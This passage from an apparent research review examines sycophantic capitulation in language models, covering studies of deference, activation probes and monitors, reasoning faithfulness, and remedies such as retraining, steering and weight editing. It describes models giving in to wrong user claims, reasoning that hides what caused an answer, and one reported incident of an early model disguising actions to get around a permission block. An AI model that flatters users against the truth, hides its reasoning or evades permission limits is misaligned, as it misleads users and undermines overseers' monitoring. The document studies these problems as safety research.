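The models also gave the same weight to advice from humans and AIs, which would be surprising if they were seeking human approval. The study does not establish whether they copied patterns from human text or learned to conform because training rewarded it.

### What approval might still explain

Models defer more to "I believe" than to "they believe", which is puzzling if approval plays no part. BASIL found this difference, as did Shapira and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues had already seen it with self-described experts.

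Some possible explanations don't involve approval. A user who passes on a friend's answer but still asks the question apparently wasn't convinced by it. Chat training also teaches models to rely on what users tell them, because users usually know their own documents and circumstances best.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, provide some support for an explanation based on credibility. They gave four models evidence that corrected a wrong answer, presenting it either as a reference note or as something the user thought. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 60.7 per cent of its mistakes after the note and 53.9 per cent after the user's version. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 53.7 and 40.0 per cent. The models thus seem to treat users as more credible than strangers but less credible than reference works. If they agreed mainly to please the user, they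 should have corrected at least as many mistakes after the user's version.

Agreement is harder to explain as the use of evidence when the user only expresses a wish. Shapira and colleagues tested prompts such as "I really want the answer to be B" and "I'd be pleased if you said B", which give no reason to think B is right. Llama gave in 57.7 per cent of the time and Qwen 73.6 per cent, compared with 57.4 and 51.3 per cent for ordinary statements of belief or doubt. At least in these two older models, a user can apparently change the answer without offering even weak evidence. The models may have been seeking approval, or they may have taken the wish as an instruction to answer B.

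Llama could distinguish wishes from reasons when instructed to consider whether the user's claims were correct. It then gave in to wishes only 4.3 per cent of the time, but still gave in to arguments 79.2 per cent of the time, down from 89.7. The instruction also reduced Llama's accuracy on MMLU from 57.0 to 35.9 per cent.

Approval could also have shaped how models use evidence. If rewards for agreement helped to strengthen the opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found, models would have learned to overweight users' opinions because people like agreement, even though the models don't seek approval in any particular conversation. They would then accept the wrong answer, but normative pressure would have led them to it. Shapira and colleagues' account is compatible with this possibility, because it mainly describes how models behave after training.

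### Resisting pressure and accepting correction

If deference and useful updating depend on some of the same parts of a model, reducing one may reduce the other. Shapira and colleagues looked for this trade-off by giving models a wrong claim on questions they had first answered correctly, and a right claim on an equal number they had first answered wrongly. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 per cent of the time and a credible source's answer 27 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 was far less sycophantic, but it also rejected nearly three quarters of the credible source's claims.

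Opus 5 may simply have been surer of its answers. But instructions against sycophancy, and steering in the open models, also lowered both rates within a single model. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

Training can produce the same trade-off. Ma and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train Llama-3.1-8B to keep right answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, its rate of giving in fell by 32.9 points, and its rate of correcting mistakes after seeing evidence fell by 53.7 points. But on questions about little-known people and things, the same kind of training reduced giving in by 41.9 points and increased correction by 9.6 points. When they trained models both to keep right answers and to correct mistakes, Llama improved at both on three of four datasets, but Qwen3-8B did so on only one.

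Simple instructions also have unpredictable effects. *SWAY* (2026) reports that telling models not to be sycophantic made Llama agree with users more, but made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus disagree more. A model that rarely agrees may therefore be rejecting correct claims as well as wrong ones. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) points out that a model that concedes less will resist more wrong claims and accept fewer right ones, even if it is no better at telling them apart.

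*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) proposes a test to distinguish these failures. After the model gives its original answer, it sees a user's unsupported claim for a second answer and a document that supports a third. A model that keeps its original answer is stubborn, one that adopts the user's is sycophantic, and one that adopts the document's has updated as it should.

The trade-off may also depend on how much a model can write before it answers. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small models multiple-choice questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With a limit of 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4 per cent of its right answers and corrected 12.3 per cent of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6 per cent and corrected 43.2 per cent, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

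Doubt raises a model's accuracy when its initial accuracy is below *c* / (*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects and *k* is the share of its right answers that it abandons. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, initial accuracy was 66 per cent, below the threshold of 76 per cent.

Lee also trained probes to distinguish wrong answers that a model would correct from those it would keep. The same probes helped predict which right answers the model would abandon when its replies were short, but with long replies they added nothing to a prediction based on the model's confidence. Correction and capitulation seemed to share a signal only when the model had little room to reason. When Lee steered Qwen3-4B without letting it reason, capitulation fell from 6.1 per cent to zero, but correction also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent.

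Shapira and colleagues told their models to return only the letter of an option, so they may have measured the trade-off where it is most severe. Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the challenges to their answers expressed doubt without giving an argument. It therefore remains uncertain whether letting a model reason before it answers would also help a frontier model after a user has argued for a wrong answer.

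## Detecting capitulation while it happens

A developer who can't stop a model from giving in to users might still detect when it does, and recheck the answer before the user sees it. The signs a monitor could look for depend on whether the model has only complied or has accepted the user's claim. If the model writes "Sydney" while its activations still mark Sydney as wrong, the monitor can detect the mismatch and raise an alarm. If the user has persuaded the model, its activations and its text both favour Sydney, so the monitor has no mismatch to detect.

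In the second case, a monitor could look only for signs of influence. It could check whether the user stated an opinion, whether the heads that carry opinions affected the answer, or whether the model answers differently without the user's remark. But the same signs appear when a user corrects a real mistake, so they can't show whether the new answer is wrong.

### What a probe learns to detect

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* trained probes to separate cases where the model gave in from cases where it did not. Such a probe could work even on a model that has accepted the user's answer. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* trained probes to detect whether the user was wrong. These help a monitor only if the model still represents the error while it agrees.

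Pandey tested the second kind on plain true and false statements. The AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe, was 0.83 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.84 for Mistral-7B and 0.85 for Qwen3-8B, but only 0.61 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each test used only 200 statements, so the figure for Gemma-2-2B could plausibly be between 0.77 and 0.89. Pandey thinks a deployed monitor would need roughly 0.9 with few false alarms, and presents the signal as a research tool.

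None of these figures measures how well a probe would catch capitulation, and they may understate it, because a developer would train the probe on the kind of prompt it has to monitor. A probe in Llama-3.1-8B separated users' wrong opinions from their right ones with an AUROC of 0.95. But detecting a wrong opinion doesn't show that the model gave in to it. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with only 3.5 per cent of wrong opinions, so even a perfect detector of them would raise about 29 alarms for each capitulation.

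A monitor could avoid most of these alarms by also checking whether the reply agrees with the user, which is usually obvious from the text. This would work only if the error signal is present when the model agrees, and the evidence for that is weak. Ying and colleagues' probes for falsehood scored only about 0.6 on answers that chat models had switched to match an expert's.

### False alarms

Capitulation is probably rare in ordinary use, which makes it hard to detect reliably. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, of which 3 per cent are capitulations. A monitor catches 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other answers. It raises 2,400 correct alarms and 9,700 false ones, so only about 20 per cent of its alarms are correct. It also misses 600 capitulations.

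This hypothetical monitor is better than Pandey's probes. If the scores for capitulations and for other answers follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor needs an AUROC of about 0.93 to catch 80 per cent of capitulations while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of other answers.

| AUROC | Other answers wrongly flagged (%) | Capitulations caught (of 3,000) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right (%) |
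|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 10 | 2,400 | 9,700 | 20 |
| 0.84 | 10 | 1,650 | 9,700 | 15 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 910 | 970 | 48 |

The last row is close to what Pandey says a deployed monitor would need. About half of its alarms would be right, but it would miss more than two thirds of the capitulations.

An easy improvement is to monitor only conversations in which the user has expressed an opinion or doubt, because a model can't capitulate in the others. If 15,000 of the 100,000 answers come from such conversations, the first monitor would raise only 1,200 false alarms among them, and 67 per cent of its alarms would be right. This assumes that it still wrongly flags only 10 per cent of the answers that aren't capitulations. A monitor that had mostly learned to detect opinions or doubts would do much worse, since every remaining conversation contains one.

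The share of a monitor's alarms that are correct also depends on the subject of the conversation. In May 2026, the software developer Simon Willison quoted an Anthropic study that found sycophantic behaviour in 25 per cent of conversations about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. At a rate of 25 per cent, 73 per cent of the first monitor's alarms would be correct. But few questions about relationships or spirituality have a checkable answer, so most of this behaviour is probably not capitulation in the narrow sense.

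How much a false alarm matters depends on what it triggers. A human reviewer could not read 12,100 answers to find 2,400, but a developer could have the model check each of them again. That also carries some risk, because models sometimes abandon right answers when asked to reconsider.

### Whether activations add anything to the text

A monitor that only reads the conversation needs no access to the model's activations, so a probe that reads those activations is worth having only if it detects capitulation better or sooner. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares activation probes with a simple text classifier that gives more weight to words that are rare in other replies. The classifier detected sycophantic replies to factual questions with an AUROC of 0.97 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B. On matters of opinion, it scored 0.91 and 0.84.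 The probes were better by only 0.01 to 0.03 for Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama.

A probe that detects sycophancy well may be responding to little more than the wording of the reply. If so, its accuracy is not evidence that the model privately disagrees.

Probes reuse numbers that the model computes anyway, whereas a text monitor often requires a second language model. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), earlier work found that probes often detect problems sooner and more efficiently than classifiers that read text.

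*Detection Without Correction* (2026) found a similar trade-off in detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model produces without pressure from a user. In all but the smallest models, the model's confidence in its choice of words indicated hallucinations better than a probe did. But where a probe worked, it could detect them before the model had written anything. Such an early warning would be very useful for monitoring capitulation, though it may not be available for models that reason at length before they answer.

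### Where a reasoning model commits itself

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before their final answer, which gives a monitor more to read and more time to act. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for the sentences in this reasoning where a model commits to the user's wrong answer.

He used school science questions that each of four small models could usually answer correctly when asked neutrally. Adding a wrong suggestion alone rarely changed the answer, so he placed each question at the end of a longer conversation in which the user had revealed doubts or a personal stake. In one conversation, the user said a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village. The user then asked what happens where tectonic plates meet and suggested "tidal waves and sedimentation" instead of earthquakes and volcanoes.

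To measure the effect of a sentence in the model's reasoning, Duszenko had the model finish the reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. If 16 of the 20 endings were right without the sentence and 5 were right with it, the sentence lowered accuracy by 55 percentage points. He called a sentence a sycophantic anchor if it lowered accuracy by at least 50 points, and a correct anchor if it raised accuracy by at least that much.

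In the tsunami example, the model at first favoured earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence, it mentioned the user's village and leaned towards tidal waves. The log odds between the two answers fell from +5.4 to −2.4. If the logarithms are natural, the odds went from about 220 to 1 in favour of the right answer to about 11 to 1 against it.

Duszenko reports 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 pieces of reasoning by R1-Distill-Llama-8B, or almost three in each. This is puzzling because accuracy can fall by 50 points at most twice before it has to recover, and only 360 sentences raised it by that much. Accuracy may have recovered in smaller steps, but some anchors may also be noise, since each estimate depends on only 20 endings.

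Probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from correct ones with 74 to 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a similar test, probes that read the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, reached only 55 to 68 per cent. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up as the model reasons. If so, a monitor can't rely on the prompt alone. It may have time to intervene during the reasoning, though, because the anchors were most common 5 to 15 per cent of the way through.

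Duszenko also used activations to predict how strongly a model leaned towards the right answer or the user's at the end of each sentence of its reasoning. He measured the lean by adding "the answer is:" to the unfinished reasoning and comparing the probabilities of the options. R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, was between 0.48 and 0.74 for a small neural network and between 0.14 and 0.46 for a linear method. The activations therefore predict what the model would say if it had to answer at once. A persuaded model would have such a lean too, so predicting it doesn't reveal a hidden judgment.

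Activations were more useful than words for some models but not for others. The table shows accuracy on a broader set of anchors, which changed the share of right endings by at least 20 points.

| Model | Activation probe (%) | Text classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9 | 76.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0 | 74.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2 | 72.3 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2 | 75.9 |

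Falcon-H1R, where the text classifier won, is unusual in combining attention with Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text so far. Duszenko suggests that the model stores the relevant information in that summary, which his probes did not read. This is possible, but his evidence for it is weak. He reports that probes on three later layers scored exactly 50 per cent, which often means that a classifier has given every sentence the same label. But he reports 79 per cent for one of those layers on another task, telling sycophantic anchors from correct ones. A fault in training the probes could explain the result just as well as the model's design.

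The anchors don't clearly support Duszenko's view that sycophancy leaves a trace because the model has to suppress what it knows. When he had Claude Opus 4.5 sort them, it classed 41 per cent as false rationalisation, meaning plausible but incorrect reasoning for the user's answer. In only 6 per cent, the model described the answer as a poor fit but chose it anyway, which is the pattern most like compliance.

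### When the reasoning and the answer part

When a model works out the right answer in its reasoning but then gives the user's wrong one, that is the closest written text can come to showing compliance. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in five models that reason about images.

The models read clocks, answered yes-or-no questions about pathology slides, solved mathematics problems with figures, and answered questions designed to reveal racial stereotypes. For each model, Islam and colleagues kept the questions it answered correctly on its own, then added a user who asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways. Other language models judged separately whether the model yielded to the user in its reasoning and whether its final answer matched the user's. On a sample of 200 cases, the judges agreed with human annotators about as well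 as the annotators agreed with each other.

The table covers prompts that included the user's claim with the question. It leaves out the 0.7 to 1.6 per cent of cases in which clean reasoning led to some other wrong answer.

| Model | Clean reasoning, right answer (%) | Clean reasoning, user's answer (%) | Sycophantic reasoning, right answer (%) | Sycophantic reasoning, other wrong answer (%) | Sycophantic reasoning, user's answer (%) |
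|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 42.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.6 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 38.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 80.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 15.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 37.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 58.8 |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 62.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 36.3 |

In the three middle columns, the reasoning and the answer disagree. Together these columns make up between 1.0 per cent (Grok) and 4.8 per cent (Claude) of cases. When the user instead challenged an answer the model had already given, the range was 0.2 to 2.8 per cent.

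In both settings, the models reasoned cleanly and then gave the user's answer in at most 0.5 per cent of cases. Even for Gemini, which did this most often, such cases made up only about 3 per cent of the answers that matched the user's. At face value, these models almost never work out the right answer and then withhold it. A monitor that flagged only contradictions between reasoning and answer would therefore miss nearly every capitulation.

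But the labels can't rule out compliance, because "sycophantic reasoning" covers very different kinds of reasoning, including open compliance. For example, the judges would apply the label if a model wrote that the clock shows 3:40, noted that the user says 8:18, and decided to go along with the user. One of the study's categories of sycophantic reasoning describes a chain that stays correct until the model commits to its answer.

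These categories record where the reasoning first went wrong. On the clock questions, the first error was in the model's description of the image in 86 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. This resembles Asch's distortion of perception, in which the subject reports seeing what the group saw. On the stereotype questions, it mostly came where the model acknowledged the user's belief and treated it as a reason to change its mind. Human annotators often disagreed about these categories, so the categories are only a rough guide.

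### Whether the written reasoning is the real cause

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is useful only if that reasoning is connected to the answer. Islam and colleagues tested this connection on questions where a model had given in to all five forms of pressure. They left the user's claim in place but replaced the model's reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, then asked only for a final answer.

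On the mathematics problems, this restored the right answer in 79.2 per cent of cases. The answer there evidently depends on the reasoning, so a monitor that detects errors in the reasoning is useful. On the pathology questions, the same change restored the right answer in only 31.4 per cent of cases. In the rest, the model gave a wrong answer despite having its own correct reasoning available. The user's claim seems to have affected these answers in a way that the reasoning did not control.

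Written reasoning can also leave out what caused the answer. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 paper cited by Islam and colleagues, found that models often fail to mention the cues that determine their conclusions, and that a user's suggestion is among the cues they mention least. A model told by a user that the answer is Sydney might argue from Sydney's size and importance without mentioning the user. A reader would see a poor argument but no sign that the user's suggestion had prompted it.

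Wording is therefore an unreliable sign of capitulation. In Duszenko's study, the word "user" was ten times as common in sycophantic anchors as in correct ones, but a monitor that looked only for that word was right 50 to 56 per cent of the time. Islam and colleagues searched for phrases of reconsideration, such as "on second thought", but one of their five models used almost none when it gave in. The length of the reasoning did not help either.

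### What developers report about frontier models

Outside researchers can usually see only the text that the most capable models produce, so evidence about these models' activations has to come from their developers. Developers publish some of it in system cards, the testing reports released with new models.

In its 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy has "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. It separately reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. Less sycophancy could mean that users persuade the model less often, or that the model voices its disagreement more often.

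Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 for sycophancy, among other behaviours, while inhibiting the model's internal representations of being evaluated. This method can show whether a model flatters users more when it doesn't recognise a test, but not whether it represents a user's claim as false while agreeing with it.

The *Claude Mythos Preview system card* comes closer to evidence that would reveal compliance. Anthropic monitored the model's activations on a large scale during training and studied its internal activity during destructive actions. In one incident, an early version acknowledged that a block on its permissions was appropriate, then tried to get around it by disguising what it was doing. During this and similar episodes, patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active, even where the model's written reasoning was ambiguous. Anthropic concludes that these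 early versions were aware that they were being deceptive.

That inference has the same weakness as inferring a mental state from an active amygdala, because it depends on how often the patterns are active when a model is not concealing anything. The incidents also involve rule-breaking, and it is unclear whether any developer has published comparable evidence about a frontier model giving in to a user on a question of fact.

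## Correcting capitulation by retraining and by changing activations

A developer who finds that a model gives in to users can train it further or change its activations or weights directly. Either approach may make the model agree less often without showing why it agreed before. The model may have learned to mention errors it had already detected or, if users had persuaded it, to trust them less. It may also have learned only to handle one familiar kind of prompt.

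### Two Llama models with the same base weights

Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B share the base weights that Meta produced by training on text prediction, but their later training differed. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* treats the pair as a natural experiment. Llama-3.1 agreed with 39 per cent of users' wrong opinions and Llama-3.3 with 3.5 per cent. Yet the attention heads that respond both to wrong opinions and to false statements hardly changed, making up 57 of the top 72 heads in the older model and 51 in the newer one.

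Pandey concludes that the later training "masks but does not remove" this machinery, which suggests that the heads still push the model towards agreement and that training hides their effect. But removing the sycophancy direction raised agreement by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1 and by 27 points in Llama-3.3. This suggests almost the opposite, that the direction made both models more likely to disagree, with a larger effect in Llama-3.3.

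The contrast between the two models is even larger in odds, which may be a better measure than points because the models started from very different rates. Removing the direction multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.5 in Llama-3.1 and by about 12 in Llama-3.3. It also reduced the gap between the models from 35.5 points to 19, so roughly half of the improvement seems to depend on this direction. We would expect this if Llama-3.3 had learned to use an error signal that had little effect on Llama-3.1's answers.

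However, the direction may partly reflect the "no" that a model is about to write. Llama-3.3 rejects nearly every wrong opinion, so removing the direction would then affect it more than Llama-3.1, even if it used its error signal no more than Llama-3.1 did. A fairer test would remove a direction computed from plain true and false statements, with no user in the prompt.

The survival of the shared heads is weaker evidence. Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B with further preference training, is 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original. Yet in both models, the rankings of heads for wrong opinions and for false statements correlate at about 0.85. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two rankings already share 7 of their top 15 heads before any chat training. The overlap is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will agree with its users.

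### Training two small models to disagree

Meta's later training could have changed many things at once, so Pandey also ran a controlled experiment, training Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B with direct preference optimization on pairs of replies. The preferred reply corrected the user when the user's opinion was wrong and agreed when it was right. Without the pairs that favored agreement, the models could have learned to contradict everyone.

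A sham version of the training used the same prompts and replies but picked the preferred reply at random. This control measures how the training procedure changes a model when the preferences teach it nothing about sycophancy.

After training, agreement with wrong opinions on new questions fell from 28 to 2 per cent in Mistral and from 52 to 28 per cent in Gemma. The test probably included only 50 wrong opinions. If so, Mistral gave in 14 times before training and once afterwards, while Gemma gave in 26 times and then 14, so the size of the effect in Gemma is quite uncertain. Before training, the same Gemma model had agreed with only 28 per cent of wrong opinions in Pandey's main tests, so the choice of questions affected its rate as much as the training did.

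To check whether the training had altered the error signal, Pandey then trained a probe to separate wrong opinions from right ones and scored it on plain true and false statements. The table gives the probe's AUROC.

| Model | Before training | After training against sycophancy | After sham training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

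All the differences are smaller than 0.05, the limit Pandey set in advance for calling them negligible. The Gemma result is not very informative because its probe was poor to begin with. But in Mistral, the probe works about as well on a model that almost never gives in as on one that gives in more than a quarter of the time.

This is not very surprising, since the training only adjusted small additions to the attention weights. But the finding makes it unlikely that Mistral had been unable to tell right opinions from wrong ones and improved by learning to do so.

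### Voicing the error or covering the tendency

The unchanged signal has two possible explanations. The models may have detected the user's error all along and learned to say so. Or they may have learned to use the error signal only when a prompt has the form "I believe the answer is … Am I correct?", and may still agree with mistaken users in other situations. Pandey warns that the models' resistance might fail under prompts that restore the old route to agreement. Every training and test prompt used the same template, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

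A better test would use kinds of pressure that the training never included, such as an expert's endorsement, an emotional appeal, or doubt expressed after the model has answered. If the trained models still resist, but start to agree again when researchers remove the error signal, they would have learned to voice errors in general. If they give in while the signal remains, the training only suppressed the tendency to agree in one kind of prompt. If they give in and the signal disappears, the new pressure has probably persuaded them.

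The test should also include users who are right, because otherwise a model that had learned to reject every claim would appear to resist all kinds of pressure.

One of Pandey's results counts against the more hopeful account. Removing the direction for false statements from the trained models reduced sycophancy by 22 per cent in Mistral and 42 per cent in Gemma. If the models were using this signal to resist users, removing it should have made them agree more. The Mistral figure is hard to interpret, however, because trained Mistral gave in only about once in 50 prompts, so the 22 per cent drop must refer to some finer measure than how often it agreed.

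### Steering a few attention heads

Retraining changes a model permanently, but a developer can adjust steering or switch it off. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. After each answer, the user expressed polite doubt without naming an alternative.

The researchers steered along the directions that their probes for capitulation had found. Steering a small set of attention heads in the middle layers worked best, although the probes there were not the most accurate. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream was right 99.6 per cent of the time, but steering the residual stream left the rate of capitulation at 41 per cent. Steering the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that transform the activations at each position separately) did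 no better and sometimes produced nonsense.

The paper reports percentages, which match a test of 164 questions. The counts below are reconstructed on that basis.

| After the user's doubt | Gemma, normal | Gemma, steered | Llama, normal | Llama, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned | 35 of 86 (41%) | 31 of 90 (34%) | 44 of 85 (52%) | 21 of 84 (25%) |
| Wrong answers corrected | 19 of 78 (24%) | 29 of 74 (39%) | 20 of 79 (25%) | 18 of 80 (23%) |

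In Llama, steering halved the rate of capitulation and hardly affected the correction of mistakes. In Gemma, it prevented only about four capitulations, which could easily be due to chance. The number of correct final answers from Gemma rose from 70 to 88, but more than half of that gain came from corrected mistakes.

This is a better outcome than Lee got by steering Qwen3-4B, which eliminated capitulation but also most corrections. However, the user in this experiment offered no evidence, so the results don't show whether the steered models would still accept a correction from a textbook.

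The accuracy of first answers barely changed. The main drawback is that stronger steering moves a model's replies further from what it would normally write. The reduction in capitulation was also smaller on other questions. On MMLU, capitulation fell from 52.0 to 44.4 per cent in Gemma and from 63.9 to 58.8 per cent in Llama. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it fell by 0.9 points in Gemma and 6.7 points in Llama.

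Two simpler methods also lowered Llama's capitulation rate on TruthfulQA, but by less than steering did. Adding a random direction to the attention heads lowered it from 51.7 to 42.7 per cent, about a third of the reduction from the chosen direction. A system prompt telling the model to stay truthful lowered it to 37.5 per cent and also made the model's first answers more accurate. On MMLU, the system prompt worked as well as steering. Neither method reduced capitulation in Gemma.

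Steered models could also keep their deferential tone. In one example, the model apologised and told the user they were "absolutely correct to question me", then repeated its correct answer that *T. rex* lived closer in time to humans than to *Stegosaurus*. This fits the finding by Vennemeyer and colleagues that researchers can change a model's agreement with wrong claims without changing its praise. An apology is therefore poor evidence that a model has given in.

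### Facts and opinions

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* examines whether the same direction works for facts and opinions. Baez and colleagues define factual sycophancy as accepting a false claim after correcting it, and opinion sycophancy as endorsing a user's opinion after taking a neutral position. They had GPT-5-mini write 3,000 opening exchanges for each kind. The user then objected with a phrase such as "That's definitely wrong", and Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B wrote the next reply.

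The researchers computed a steering direction for each kind of sycophancy and tested each direction on both kinds. They also tested whether a probe trained on one kind could detect the other.

| Measure | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| AUROC of the factual probe on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| AUROC of the factual probe on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
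| Largest change in opinion sycophancy, opinion direction (points) | 80 | 59 |
| Largest change in opinion sycophancy, factual direction (points) | 82 | 19 |

The two kinds of sycophancy look nearly identical in Gemma but almost unrelated in Llama. A developer who corrected only one kind in Llama might therefore leave the other largely intact.

Part of the similarity in Gemma may come from the wording of its replies. The researchers read the activations at the end of each reply, and a simple text classifier could detect most of Gemma's sycophantic replies. Shared phrases of apology could make the probes transfer well. They explain the steering results less convincingly, since steering with either direction changed whether Gemma endorsed the user's opinion.

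Baez and colleagues then compared two ways of steering Llama. The lowest rates with one direction computed from both kinds of example were 11 per cent for factual sycophancy and 14 per cent for opinion sycophancy. The lowest rates with separate directions, each with its own adjustable strength, were 9 and 7 per cent. They ignored settings at which more than a tenth of the replies clearly neither gave in nor held firm, because such replies usually meant that steering had damaged the model's writing.

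The improvement for opinions is substantial, but the comparison gives the separate directions an advantage. They have two adjustable strengths instead of one, and so many more settings to try, which would probably make the best result somewhat lower even if the directions were quite similar. The 9 and 7 per cent may also come from different settings, in which case no single setting achieves both.

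A model could also have a low rate of factual sycophancy in this study without defending the truth. In one exchange, the user rejected a correct account of the Christian doctrine of original sin, and Gemma replied that it was "good to question and explore beliefs". The researchers counted this as not sycophantic because Gemma did not accept the user's claim, but Gemma didn't repeat the correction either. GPT-5-mini had written the original correction, so Gemma and Llama may not have known the fact themselves.

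### Editing one weight matrix

In *Belief Without Justification* (2026), Noël edited the weights directly, without training. In ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, he traced sycophancy to a single weight matrix in one MLP.

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. Singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern in the input (v) and writes one pattern to the output (u), with a strength given by its singular value (σ). If the strengths are 10, 3 and 1, the first part has the largest effect. Reducing the 10 to 6 weakens that part without changing the others.

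Weakening the dominant part of the chosen matrix reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, and strengthening it increased sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts. The edit failed only on Mistral-7B-v0.3, where the behaviour seemed to be spread across many parts of the weights. Noël had predicted this failure from the weights alone. Pandey's preference training worked very well on an earlier version of Mistral-7B, so a failed edit doesn't mean that retraining will fail too.

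Noël's companion paper, *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* (2026), reports that the singular values can also be used to choose which layer to edit and how strong an edit is safe. Strong edits damaged other abilities, but in the small model Gemma-4-E2B, the edit both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning. If these results hold up, the method could reduce sycophancy without needing examples of it or making the model more expensive to run.

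Noël describes sycophancy as a conflict between truthfulness and compliance, in which a model disavows a fact that it would state correctly if asked neutrally. But a persuaded model would also disavow the fact, and the edit doesn't distinguish persuasion from compliance. The dominant part of a matrix may also do much more than make a model defer, so weakening it might make the model respond less to anything in the prompt, including good evidence. An obvious check is to test whether the edited model still accepts corrections from reliable sources, as Shapira and colleagues did with their own edited models.

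The location is also hard to reconcile with other studies. Genadi and colleagues found that steering MLPs had little effect, and Chen and colleagues greatly reduced agreement by changing a few attention heads. These results can all be true if attention heads bring the user's opinion to the position where the reply begins and a later MLP helps turn it into an answer. Interrupting either step would reduce capitulation. An edit that works therefore shows where researchers can interrupt the process, but the process may start to go wrong elsewhere.

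### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

A model that is only complying already registers the user's error, so developers should reward it for pointing the error out. They could collect questions that the model answers correctly on its own and reward it for giving the same answers under pressure. If the user has persuaded the model, developers should teach it how much weight a claim deserves. They would need to show it similar claims, some right and some wrong, from sources of varying reliability, and reward it for changing its answer when the evidence is good enough.

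The two remedies overlap more than this suggests, since both reward the answer "Canberra" when a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. They differ in the other examples the model sees. Pandey's training data fall between the two, because they include users who are right, but the model can judge a user's reliability only if it already knows the answer.

If it is useful to distinguish models that comply from models that are persuaded, a remedy for compliance should leave the use of evidence intact, because the complying model's judgment was never at fault. The results are mixed. When Shapira and colleagues made models defer less to users, the models also accepted less from reliable sources, which suggests that both kinds of deference have a common cause. Genadi and colleagues steered Llama's activations and reduced capitulation while largely preserving the model's ability to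 be corrected.

The type of pressure might explain this difference, but that explanation is doubtful at best. Genadi and colleagues and Lee both used bare pushback, yet Lee still lost most corrections. The explanation rests on the fact that Shapira and colleagues used claims that named an answer, which a model may retrieve in place of its own. Chen and colleagues found signs that the right answer survives bare pushback. If so, a remedy for compliance would work better against bare pushback than against claims that name an answer.

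If a model is merely complying, we would also expect it to give in less often when researchers strengthen its representation of the truth. But Gemma-3-4B gave in just as often when Genadi and colleagues steered it towards truthfulness. This is evidence against mere compliance in that model, unless the steering direction captured something other than what the model represents about its own answer.

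The remedy for persuasion also has problems. One version of Atwell and colleagues' training made a small model trust users and third parties almost equally, but did not teach it how much to trust either.

None of these studies determined whether a model had complied or accepted and then compared the two remedies. An experiment could do this within one model by separating capitulations where an error signal is present from those where it is absent. If the distinction matters, training the model to state its errors should help mainly in the first group, and training it to weigh claims should help mainly in the second. If both kinds of training help equally in both groups, developers could choose a remedy without making the diagnosis.

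Neither remedy works well for opinions. When a user insists that modern art is the greatest form of art, the model has no factual error to report, and the user's confidence isn't evidence about a fact. A developer has to decide how firmly the model should stay neutral, because that can't be determined from its activations.
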